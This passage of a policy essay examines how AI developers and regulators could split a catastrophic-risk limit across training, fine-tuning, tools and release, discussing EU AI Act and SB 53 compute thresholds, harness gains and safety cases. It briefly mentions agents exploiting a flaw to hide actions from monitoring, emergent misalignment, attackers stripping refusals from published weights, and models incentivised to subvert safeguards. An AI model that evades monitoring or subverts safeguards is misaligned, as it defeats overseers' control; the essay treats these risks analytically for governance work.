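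Filtering also left other abilities largely unchanged. In the protein study, performance on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats, a unit of prediction error, and Maiwald and colleagues used a statistical test to rule out a change of more than 0.02 nats. When they removed only some groups of viral proteins from a mid-sized model's data, performance on the remaining groups barely fell. If language models behave similarly, a developer could reduce a model's biological risk without re-estimating its cyber risk. It may then be easier to separate risks by type of harm than by stage.

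The six models with no detectable emergent misalignment are weaker evidence of independence. Finding no difference in two runs doesn't show that there is none, especially when random variation could hide a moderate effect. For example, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.99 points in its first run, which was just small enough to be chance, and 2.06 in its second, which almost certainly was not chance. The tiny average shift in Qwen3.8-27B is more convincing because it held across several datasets, but it comes from only one model.

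OpenAI roughly halved several sources of biology-related data when training gpt-oss, and expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two performed about equally well. *Deep Ignorance* may have reached a different result because its filter removed much more. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught about 98% of the relevant documents in their tests, whereas a model trained on half the usual material may still learn most of it. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways. If the amount removed does explain the different results, a training team can't assume that halving the hazardous data halves the risk it passes on.

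### How common and how large the interactions are

Nobody has measured how often stages interact across a representative set of decisions. Published experiments probably make interactions look more common than they are, because researchers tend to test pairs of choices that they expect to affect each other, and surprising results attract more attention. In those experiments, stages were closest to independent when they acted on different things, such as a filter for biology and further training on general text. Interactions appeared repeatedly when two choices affected the same hazardous knowledge or the same refusals, and those choices are also the most likely to matter for a limit on mass deaths.

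Where interactions occurred, they were often as large as the original effect. Further training erased the benefit of filtering in protein models, and training on insecure code did serious harm to one language model but no detectable harm to another. In the invented budget, if a developer credited a filter with removing 30 units and a downstream user restored the filtered knowledge, the total would be 30 units higher than planned, which is more than the reserve of 20.

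Turning these test results into units of risk would take much better evidence. Most of the filtering experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the largest models in the emergent misalignment study did not all respond the same way. The biology and medicine tests mostly measured knowledge, while an attacker also needs materials, skill and time. If one of those is the main obstacle, restoring a model's knowledge might raise the risk only slightly, but if knowledge is the main obstacle, a change of a few points on a test could matter a great deal.

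None of the experiments varied decisions at all four stages of the invented example, so a developer who accepted every result would still have to guess the combined effect. The evidence is strong enough to reject a general assumption that stages are independent, but too weak to give developers a standard correction to add to their totals.

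## Dividing a capability or compute threshold

Most developers set capability thresholds instead of limits on risk, and the EU and California decide which developers have extra duties largely by counting training computation. A developer that can't reliably split a total risk might try to split a capability or compute threshold instead. Computation is easy to split because the operations used at each stage add up to the total. Capability is much harder to split because pretraining (the first and largest phase of training), fine-tuning and tools do not each supply a measurable part of what a model can do.

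### Why computation adds up

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a rule of thumb for the computation used to train a common type of language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C = 6PD, where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore takes 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning it on another 100 billion tokens adds 3 × 10^23, or 1%, for a total of 3.03 × 10^25. The two amounts can be added without estimating any interaction between them, because an operation counts the same whatever the developer did before it.

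A developer could divide a limit on computation with some confidence. To stay below 4 × 10^25 floating-point operations, it could allow 3 × 10^25 for pretraining and 0.6 × 10^25 for later training, and keep the rest in reserve. The shares would not be fully independent, because if the pretraining team doubled the number of parameters, each token of fine-tuning would take twice as much computation. But the fine-tuning team needs to know only the number of parameters to plan its run, and it can stop when its allowance runs out.

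However, the legal thresholds determine which developers have to assess and reduce the risks of their models. They do not cap computation, which does not itself harm anyone.

### What counts under each law

Under Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. A separate threshold of 10^23 operations indicates whether a model is general-purpose at all. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the draft set this threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of the small models it had used as examples were research projects outside the law's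 intended scope.

The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples of what to include and exclude.

| Counted towards 10^25 | Need not be counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
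| Training that produced any weights the model inherits | Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one |
| | Training separate models that score this one's answers |
| | Experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something |

The compute count continues after pretraining because the Commission treats everything the original developer later does to a model, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer has to estimate the total before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP. If it expects to stay below, it has to keep monitoring its compute use. A risk budget would need a similar running total, which is feasible here because compute from different stages can be added together.

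The figures are still approximate. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a reported 9 × 10^24 could be anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Developers also supply the figures themselves. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses a threshold ten times higher. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its first run would cross the threshold if later training added more than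 1 × 10^25.

#### Amendments so far

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems. The amendments did not suspend or defer the existing duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and the Commission has been able to fine those models' developers since 2 August 2026.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities, based on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. But in April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He expected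 tens of models to pass the threshold within months. As of late November, the threshold appears unchanged.

The Commission may have reissued its guidelines on general-purpose models in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's July summary, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the same 10^23 figure as the 2025 text.

### Three modifiers who each stay below one third

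Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties for the modified model, becoming its "provider" in legal terms, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

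The European Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training on the same data takes more computation when the model is larger. It acknowledged that few modifications would meet the threshold at first, and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to keep these duties from falling on most companies that fine-tune a model.

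The next hypothetical case applies the rule to the model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, one third of which is 1 × 10^25. Three companies modify the model in turn, each using 0.9 × 10^25 operations and building on the previous company's version.

| Invented modifier | Added, as a share of the first model's computation | Added, as a share of the computation in the version received | Total so far |
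|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Second | 30% | 23% | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Third | 30% | 19% | 5.7 × 10^25 |

Each of the three companies adds less than one third of the original amount, but together they add 2.7 × 10^25 operations, or 90% of it. The guidelines contain no rule for adding up modifications by successive companies. They refer to "the modification" in the singular and compare it with "the original model", without specifying whether the second company's original is the first model or the version it received. Under either reading, none of the three companies would become a provider by the one-third test.

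If "the original" means the version each company received, the rule becomes looser with every step. If each company in a chain added just under a third of the computation already used, the total would be multiplied by about 4/3 each time. The model would embody about 2.4 times its original computation after three steps and about 4.2 times after five, and no company would count as a new provider. The check that the ten releases passed had the same flaw, because it compared each release only with the previous one.

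The Commission does require a developer that builds on existing weights to include the computation used to train them when it estimates whether its own model has passed 10^25. This brings the total for the third company's version to 5.7 × 10^25, but that total does not determine which company is responsible for the model.

That leaves a gap in the Commission's reasoning. The Commission gives large modifiers new duties because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification changes the systemic risk. If three unrelated modifiers together made a 90% addition, that would be at least as hard for the original provider to foresee, but none of the three would take on those duties.

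The Commission has some discretion to close the gap in individual cases. The one-third figure is only indicative, the guidelines require case-by-case assessment, and they do not bind the EU's Court of Justice. If the third company's version were far more dangerous than the first model, the Commission could argue that the change was significant whatever the percentage. The company could reply that its own modification had changed little. If the three companies were working on the original provider's behalf, their computation would count as the provider's, and the gap would not arise.

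If a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model used and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set the limit at one third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model classed as posing systemic risk, that is about 0.33 × 10^25. All three companies would then exceed that limit and become providers. Secrecy about the original training run can therefore make the rule about three times stricter for everyone who builds on this model, which is probably not what the Commission intended.

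A simple fix would be to keep a running total with the weights. Each company would pass on the first model's figure and the sum of all later additions, and the duties would begin with whichever company took that sum past one third of the first figure. In the example, that is the second company, at 1.8 × 10^25. However, it would bear duties that the first company avoided by modifying the model earlier, and when weights are published, nobody can make an anonymous modifier report what it added. Still, adding up the figures is easy, so the missing rule is a gap in the guidelines rather than a limit on measurement.

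### What the total leaves out

Even a perfect count of computation could miss a large change in capability. The European Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and recent models show several ways the proxy fails.

Developers can improve how they spend computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less computation than the run for the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5. Epoch attributes this to OpenAI's focus on expanding post-training, the training that follows pretraining. A regulator who ranked the two models by computation would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

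Epoch expected this reversal to be temporary. It thought OpenAI would probably return to larger compute totals once it had learned how to expand post-training productively, and that OpenAI's next flagship model would use more compute than GPT-4.5. Compute may therefore remain a fair guide to the trend over several years but a misleading one for individual models.

The EU's legal total also excludes experiments that improve a model only through what researchers learn. This exclusion is reasonable because one experiment may inform ten later models, and nobody could say how much of it belongs to each. But it leaves out a large part of what makes new models better. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. OpenAI's spending on computation for research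 and development was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more computation in total than developing GPT-4.5.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, creates a similar gap. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a small model on private data, and 1 × 10^24 operations to generate that data with a much larger model. The company has to count both, for a total of 6 × 10^24, but not the 3 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model. The small model therefore falls below the EU's threshold, even if it gained much of the larger model's capability in one dangerous field.

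The California Legislature anticipated failures of this kind in its findings for *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

#### Gains without any more training

The largest gap concerns additions that barely count as training, such as changes to the harness, the software around a model that controls what information it sees, what it can store and which tools it can use. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI reasoning tests, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context,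 the information it works from at any moment.

The Foundation published both scores on the same day, so the difference does not reflect progress over time. It treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models, but the higher score is the relevant one for a safety threshold if customers or attackers can use a similar harness. If a developer had set a threshold of 80% on such a test and used only the standard harness, the model would have scored 17 points below the threshold, even though it could score 20 points above it with the other harness. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous ability, and other tests may be less sensitive to the harness.

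*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as tool use, better prompting and having a model generate several answers and select the best. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute would have raised performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey drew on published results for models that are now old, so its multiples are not a forecast for current systems.

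Even if the figures apply only to the past, they show how badly the one-third rule can misjudge a modification. In the hypothetical case, 1% of the original computation is 3 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the amount that would make a modifier a provider. If that modification improved performance on some task as much as a fivefold increase in training computation, it would match the effect of 12 × 10^25 additional operations, four times the original run.

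### Why capability cannot be shared out the same way

The compute-equivalent gain is perhaps the best available attempt to measure capability in a common unit. If it worked generally, a developer could convert the gains from fine-tuning, tools and harnesses into equivalent amounts of computation, and divide a capability threshold as easily as a compute limit.

Expressing techniques as equivalent increases in training computation fails when they are combined. Suppose two techniques each improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. Together they might match a 25-fold increase if they help in unrelated ways, but still only a fivefold increase if both correct the same weakness. For the model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the combined equivalent would be between 15 × 10^25 and 75 × 10^25. The gain also varies by task, as Davidson and colleagues stressed. A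 web browser can help a model answer a question about yesterday's news without improving its algebra.

Test scores are no better as a unit, because a gain in score doesn't measure an amount of ability contained in the harness. Astra scored 37.2 percentage points higher with one harness than with the other. The same change of harness could not have added 37.2 points to a model that already scored 80%, and it might have added almost nothing to a model too weak to use the extra context. The size of the gain also depends on the scale. Astra's shortfall from a perfect score fell from 37.3 points to 0.1, a reduction by a factor of 373.

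In a hypothetical example, a company divides the score anyway, using a test of 100 tasks that resemble steps in a biological attack. Analysts have estimated that a model able to complete 45 of them would exceed the main example's budget of 100 units, so 45 is the capability threshold. The company allots 25 tasks to training, 10 to fine-tuning and 10 to tools, then tests each addition separately.

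| Invented test version | Tasks completed | Gain over the trained model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 20 | None |
| With fine-tuning | 30 | 10 |
| With tools | 25 | 5 |
| With fine-tuning and tools | 50 | 30 |

Every team has kept to its allowance. Adding the separate results gives 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 tasks, but the full system completes 50 and crosses the threshold. Perhaps fine-tuning taught the model to plan long procedures, which helped little until it had tools to carry them out. As with the hazardous knowledge and the published weights, neither team's own test would have revealed the interaction.

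### Leaving room for what comes later

A developer can avoid the problem of dividing a threshold by keeping one capability threshold for the complete system. It tests the trained model with the strongest additions it can reasonably foresee, then sets the gate at each earlier stage low enough that later additions would not take the model past the threshold. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues carried out the testing step by training the model as a well-funded attacker might.

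The additions that testers should make to the model depend on who will be able to change it after the gate. For a hosted model, testers should include the tools and fine-tuning that customers can use, and any the developer plans to add. For published weights, they should assume that someone will remove the refusals, restore filtered knowledge and build a better harness. In both cases, they should test the additions together.

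Testing covers only techniques that already exist, so the developer needs a margin for later improvements. The most direct evidence for the size of that margin is the record of earlier models. For each model, the developer compares the best score its testers achieved at release with the best score anyone achieved over the following months. Suppose the largest such gain on the invented test was 5 tasks in three months and 15 in a year.

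The relevant period is the time the developer would need to notice a gain and act on it. A developer that retests a hosted model every three months and can restrict it at once might use a margin of 5. Nobody can recall published weights, so the one-year margin of 15 is only a minimum for them.

The training team also needs a limit for the model on its own, before anyone has fine-tuned it or given it tools. If earlier models that completed 10, 15 and 20 tasks alone completed 30, 40 and 50 with every known addition, the gates can be derived from those results.

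| Invented plan | Threshold for the complete system | Margin for future gains | Highest score allowed with known additions | Gate for the trained model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, retested every three months | 45 | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| Published weights | 45 | At least 15 | 30 or lower | 10 or lower |

The model in the example completed 20 tasks alone, so it would have failed the training gate under either release plan, even though 20 is well below 45. A model that completed 13 could continue if the company planned to host it, but not if it planned to publish the weights. The training team therefore has to know the release plan or assume the weights will be published, so the gates can't be applied independently.

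Data alone can't determine how large the margin should be. A record of five or ten models probably doesn't include the worst case, so there is reason to set the margin above the largest past gain, especially for an irreversible release. But a gate at 10 tasks will also catch many models that would never have reached 45. It makes sense to respond to a failure at an early gate with fuller tests or stronger safeguards first, and to halt the work if those do not bring the complete system back below the threshold. The developer should also leave a larger margin if its testers may have missed abilities the model already has.

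A margin is an estimate of other people's future progress, so it can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. The gates in the table assume that a trained model that completes 10 tasks will complete 30 with additions. If a new harness raised that 30 to 45, the complete system would reach the threshold even without allowing for further gains, and the gate of 10 would be far too high.

Changes in how developers train models can have the same effect. When OpenAI shifted its effort towards post-training for GPT-5, earlier models became a weaker guide to how much post-training could add. A developer that had calibrated its pretraining gate on models like GPT-4.5 might have approved a model with too little room left for those gains.

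Outsiders also gain access to better models, which they can use to improve an older one, for example by generating training data. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that frontier capabilities would probably become widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. A margin based on the models available at release could therefore be too small a year later.

The test can also stop measuring improvement. Once a model scores 99.9%, a better harness can hardly raise its score, even if it greatly improves what the model can do elsewhere. A developer that kept using the test would record almost no gain and might conclude that a small margin was enough. The developer needs harder tasks before its models approach the maximum score. It also needs to run older models on those tasks, or it will have to start over in building the record of gains it uses to set the margin.

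## Setting limits when contributions do not add

When stage contributions do not add, a developer needs more than fixed shares to limit the total. It can re-estimate the whole risk at every gate, attach conditions to each share, forbid particular combinations of choices, or count all later risk against an irreversible decision. These methods require different amounts of estimation and fail in different ways, and a developer can combine them.

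### One cap, re-estimated at every gate

The simplest alternative is to leave the limit of 100 units undivided. At each gate, the developer estimates the risk of the complete model, including the effects of everything planned for later stages, and compares the estimate with the limit. A training team that wanted to keep hazardous knowledge in the data would have to estimate the effect after release, under the planned access.

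*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar procedure, based on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A risk tier is a band of expected harm with its own required safeguards. Before pretraining, the developer forecasts the model's abilities from the planned computation, data and design, and assigns the model to a preliminary tier. The developer puts some of that tier's safeguards in place immediately, such as protection against theft of the weights, but only needs to plan others, such as refusals. It then tests the model at checkpoints during pretraining, at the end of pretraining, and during and after post-training. It reassesses a released model if a skilled new group of attackers appears, someone finds a way around the safeguards, or new tools make the model more capable.

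Caputo and colleagues add a safety buffer to each tier so that measurement error doesn't put a borderline model in too low a tier. The buffer grows with the size of the error and the seriousness of the risk. Forecasts made before training are probably the least accurate, so a developer with a single cap could require lower estimates at the early gates than at later ones, as in this invented case.

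| Invented gate | Estimated total, later stages included | Highest estimate allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 | 50 | Training starts |
| After training | 72 | 65 | Fails; the company drops its plan for anonymous access, which lowers the estimate to 62 |
| After fine-tuning | 66 | 70 | Work continues |
| Before release | 76 | 80 | Release goes ahead |
| Three months after release | 95 | 80 | Fails; the company restricts access, which lowers the estimate to 74 |

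The highest estimate allowed at release is 80 because the budget still holds 20 units in reserve. Tiers alone would be too coarse. If one tier ran from 50 to 100 units, a model could rise from 55 to 95 without anyone having to respond.

#### Safety cases before training continues

The estimate at each gate needs a supporting argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Anthropic wrote in a set of sketches that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system, which is the number a re-estimated cap requires.

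In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines require a colleague to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

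The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A training run could therefore pass its review because the sandbox was secure, even if the resulting model would exceed the cap once customers could use it. OpenAI has since described reviews for its deployment stages too. To work as a re-estimated cap, each review would have to include a forecast for later stages.

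#### Costs and failures

Estimating the whole risk five times takes more time and resources than having each team estimate its own part once, and a failed gate can take even more. When OpenAI tightened its security requirements in August 2026, a significant number of training and evaluation workloads for its Astra models had to wait for upgraded environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also reports that where monitoring covered inference (running a model), it increased computation by an estimated 20%.

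A single cap also leaves each team without a limit of its own. If the training team's choices use 70 of the 80 available units, the release team has only 10 left, when the company has spent the most money and customers are waiting. Giving each team a provisional share can reduce this problem if everyone treats the shares as planning figures and the cap on the joint estimate as the actual limit.

Repeated attempts at one gate can also weaken it. Suppose a model that exceeds the cap has a 10% chance of passing any one review because of estimation error. If the developer commissions five independent reviews and needs only one pass, the model's chance of getting through rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A developer should therefore keep the failed estimates and explain what changed before trying again.

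A more basic difficulty is that the estimate may be least reliable for the most dangerous systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

### Shares with conditions

A conditional share is valid only while stated assumptions about the other stages hold. Teams can work separately for longer with a conditional share than with a re-estimated cap, because nobody has to recalculate the total until an assumption changes.

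Systems engineers have a method for this, called assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s to check programs that run at the same time. Each part of a system has a contract, under which it delivers a guarantee, G, as long as its surroundings satisfy an assumption, A. The basic rule for combining two parts is:

If part 1 delivers G whenever A holds, and part 2 always delivers A, then the two together deliver G.

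The two delivery drivers could have used such a contract. The second driver promises to take at most 50 minutes if she leaves by 3:45, and the first promises to hand over the parcel by then. Together, these promises guarantee delivery by 4:35, and neither driver needs to know the other's route.

In the two-choice example, the training team could promise that leaving the hazardous knowledge in the model adds at most 10 units, provided the weights stay private. The release team could promise that publishing the weights adds at most 5, provided the knowledge is gone. Both promises are true, but if nobody guarantees either assumption, the company can still publish a model with the knowledge, at 140 units. Someone has to match every assumption with another team's guarantee, and at least one guarantee must not depend on the others.

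#### When a condition stops holding

The training team has to rely on a promise about the future, which a thief could break even if the release team keeps its word. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that someone steals the weights and publishes them at the start of the year. With the knowledge left in, the model's risk for that year is:

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 140 = 26 units

The share was based on 20 units. The other 6 come from relying on a condition that might fail, and the developer should include them from the start. The more conditions a share depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If a share depends on 12 independent conditions, each with a 99% chance of holding for a year, the chance that all 12 hold is only about 89%.

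OpenAI's approach to training also depends on conditions, such as effective sandboxing and monitoring. It relies on these more heavily during training because it is less certain then that the model will behave as intended. But in October 2026 the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Any share of the limit that assumed complete monitoring would have been invalid while the exploit existed, and the team using that share would have had no reason to stop.

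This is the usual way conditional shares fail, so each condition needs someone to monitor it and a rule for what happens when it lapses. OpenAI's guidelines have such a rule, which 卜 reports requires staff who discover a problem that might invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, to immediately start a prepared plan to pause all affected training.

Response speed also matters. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour may be fast enough to stop a model from learning bad behavior in training, but a model that had already reached an outside system could do serious damage in that time.

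Outside checks can reveal false assumptions before anything goes wrong. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their safeguards and whether monitors could detect reasoning about doing so. A team responsible for internal use could base its share of the limit on the assumption that training gives no such incentive, or that monitors can detect such reasoning, and would want to know if Apollo found that assumption false.

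### Rules on combinations

If one known pair of choices causes most of the excess risk, forbidding the pair may be easier than recalculating everyone's share. In the two-choice example, the cap is exceeded only when both choices are made, so the company may leave the hazardous knowledge in the model or publish the weights, but not both.

US rules for transporting hazardous materials by road allow a carrier to transport cyanides or acids, but not both on the same truck if mixing them would produce hydrogen cyanide, a poisonous gas. Regulators can set this limit without deciding how much of the danger to attribute to the acid.

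A developer can also allow a combination but require extra safeguards for it. OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring requirement applied to reinforcement learning and evaluations only if they involved tools and the model was at least as capable as its Sol model. When OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all Astra inference involving tools.

To write such rules, the developer lists the choices that could interact, estimates the joint risk of each combination, and forbids those above the cap. Staff can then follow the rules without estimating any risks, which is a considerable advantage over the other limits. The rules also don't require precise estimates. If the estimate of 140 units for the example's pair were 25% too high, the true figure would be 112, which is still above 100.

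The work of checking combinations grows quickly with the number of choices. Twenty yes-or-no choices form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A developer that checks only pairs could approve three choices that are safe two at a time but dangerous together. Similarly, the doubly protected model in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments failed only when it faced two downstream changes at once. If the developer had published that model's weights, it could not have stopped an attacker from combining the two changes.

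A list of forbidden combinations is therefore most useful for choices the developer still controls. It also needs to be used with a cap on total risk, because a plan can avoid every forbidden combination and still accumulate too many small risks.

The company must also decide which team has to change its plans when they conflict with another team's. If training decisions always take priority, the research team can rule out an open release just by keeping the hazardous data. If executives have already promised an open release, the research team has to filter out that data. The company should settle this before training starts, while removing the knowledge is still relatively easy.

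### Charging a decision with everything it makes possible

Re-estimation and conditional shares work only if someone can act when the estimates change. Once the weights are public, a higher estimate can only help governments or potential victims prepare. Before deciding whether to release the weights, the developer should therefore count all the later risk that release would make possible as part of the risk of release.

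The procedure starts with a forecast of what other people will do with the model in each future year, including fine-tuning it, removing its refusals and connecting it to better tools. Because the example's cap applies to every year, the amount counted against it is the risk in the worst year rather than in the first. The following figures are invented.

| Invented year after publication | Added risk in that year | Combined share for release and downstream use |
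|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 50 |
| Second | 20 | 50 |
| Third | 60 | 50 |

Publishing the model counts as 60 units against the limit, so the developer shouldn't publish it, even though the first two years look safe. The developer could instead offer the model as a hosted service for two years and then restrict or withdraw it. By then, it might also find that the forecast was too pessimistic.

Because later techniques can make an old model more capable, Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping similar older models and testing a representative of each group whenever a new technique appears. For published weights, the results would come too late to change the decision to release them, but they could improve the forecast for the next model.

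The method needs long-range forecasts of other people's progress, and it will sometimes block a model that would have been harmless. Risk can also fall over time if defenders patch software faster or companies screen orders for dangerous biological materials more carefully. Counting the risk in the worst plausible year against the limit ignores much of this decline, which seems reasonable when the potential harm is mass deaths but excessive when a model's likely harms are small. A forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it allows a release that nobody can correct.

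Counting everything against the release team also gives downstream companies less reason to be careful, since the harm they might do is already counted. A regulator can deal with this by giving those companies separate duties, such as screening requests, without counting the same units again.

#### Keeping decisions reversible

A developer can make a decision count less against the limit by making it easier to undo. Even if a company never releases a misaligned model's weights, deleting the model doesn't remove its influence from new models trained on its outputs. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants training systems to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, so that staff can remove the effects. Without those records, using a model to help train its successors would be much closer to publishing it in how hard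 it is to undo, so it should count more against the limit.

### The objection that safety belongs to the whole system

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents a more fundamental objection to dividing a limit into shares. She argues that safety is an emergent property, arising from how a system's parts work together in a particular environment. Nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. A highly reliable valve could still cause an accident by opening at the wrong moment.

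On this view, accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. Leveson's examples include Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Sensors in its legs produced brief signals when the legs unfolded, as engineers expected. The software probably interpreted those signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. If engineers had set separate failure-rate limits for the legs and the software, both could have been within their limits.

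Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. Designers decide what the whole system must never do, then work out which technical and organisational controls will prevent it. They still assign responsibilities to separate teams, but not quantities of risk. The rule against publishing a model with hazardous knowledge fits this approach well.

#### The reply from probabilistic risk assessment

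Probabilistic risk assessment is the method nuclear engineers use to estimate how often a reactor core might suffer damage. Its practitioners can reply that they don't treat the parts in isolation either. They begin with an event such as a broken pipe and follow the possible sequences through the whole plant. If an accident needs two safeguards to fail, they calculate:

P(accident) = P(broken pipe) × P(first fails, given the broken pipe) × P(second fails, given both earlier events)

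The conditional probabilities include the interactions. In the earlier case of two safeguards that each failed once in 100 times and sometimes shared a cause, the second would fail about 11% of the time, rather than 1%, once the first had failed. Using 11% gives the right total. Engineers can then trace how much each part contributes and give designers targets, as long as they recalculate when the design changes.

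This answers Leveson for interactions that analysts have identified and can estimate, but it doesn't help with interactions nobody thought of, like the one in the lander. It also works less well for AI models, which lack the known failure rates of mechanical parts and can behave in ways their developers did not specify. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi raises a related concern about OpenAI's guidelines, which rely on listing the risks. He considers them a large improvement but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

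The disagreement matters less for a re-estimated cap than for fixed shares. Leveson and the risk analysts both require someone to study the whole system, which no one does when separate teams make their own estimates and add them up.

#### Safety cases that start with the parts

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) try to assess both individual subsystems and the whole system. The developer defines the whole system and the outcomes it must avoid, divides it into subsystems, and assesses how each could cause a catastrophe on its own, then what they could do together. The supporting arguments fall into four categories: the AI can't cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

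The order of work suits a risk budget because a developer must assess the whole system, not only its parts, before approving it. But the subsystems are parts of a system in use, such as groups of AI agents, rather than stages in a model's life cycle. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions and say only that the framework could be adapted to decisions about continued training.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that much of the work on frontier AI safety cases relies too heavily on looking for problems in a finished model. In established safety engineering, a safety case begins with development and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it passed its test flights. Feakins and colleagues also object to Hilton and colleagues' proposal for a separate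 "pretraining safety case", because it would split up decisions that affect one another.

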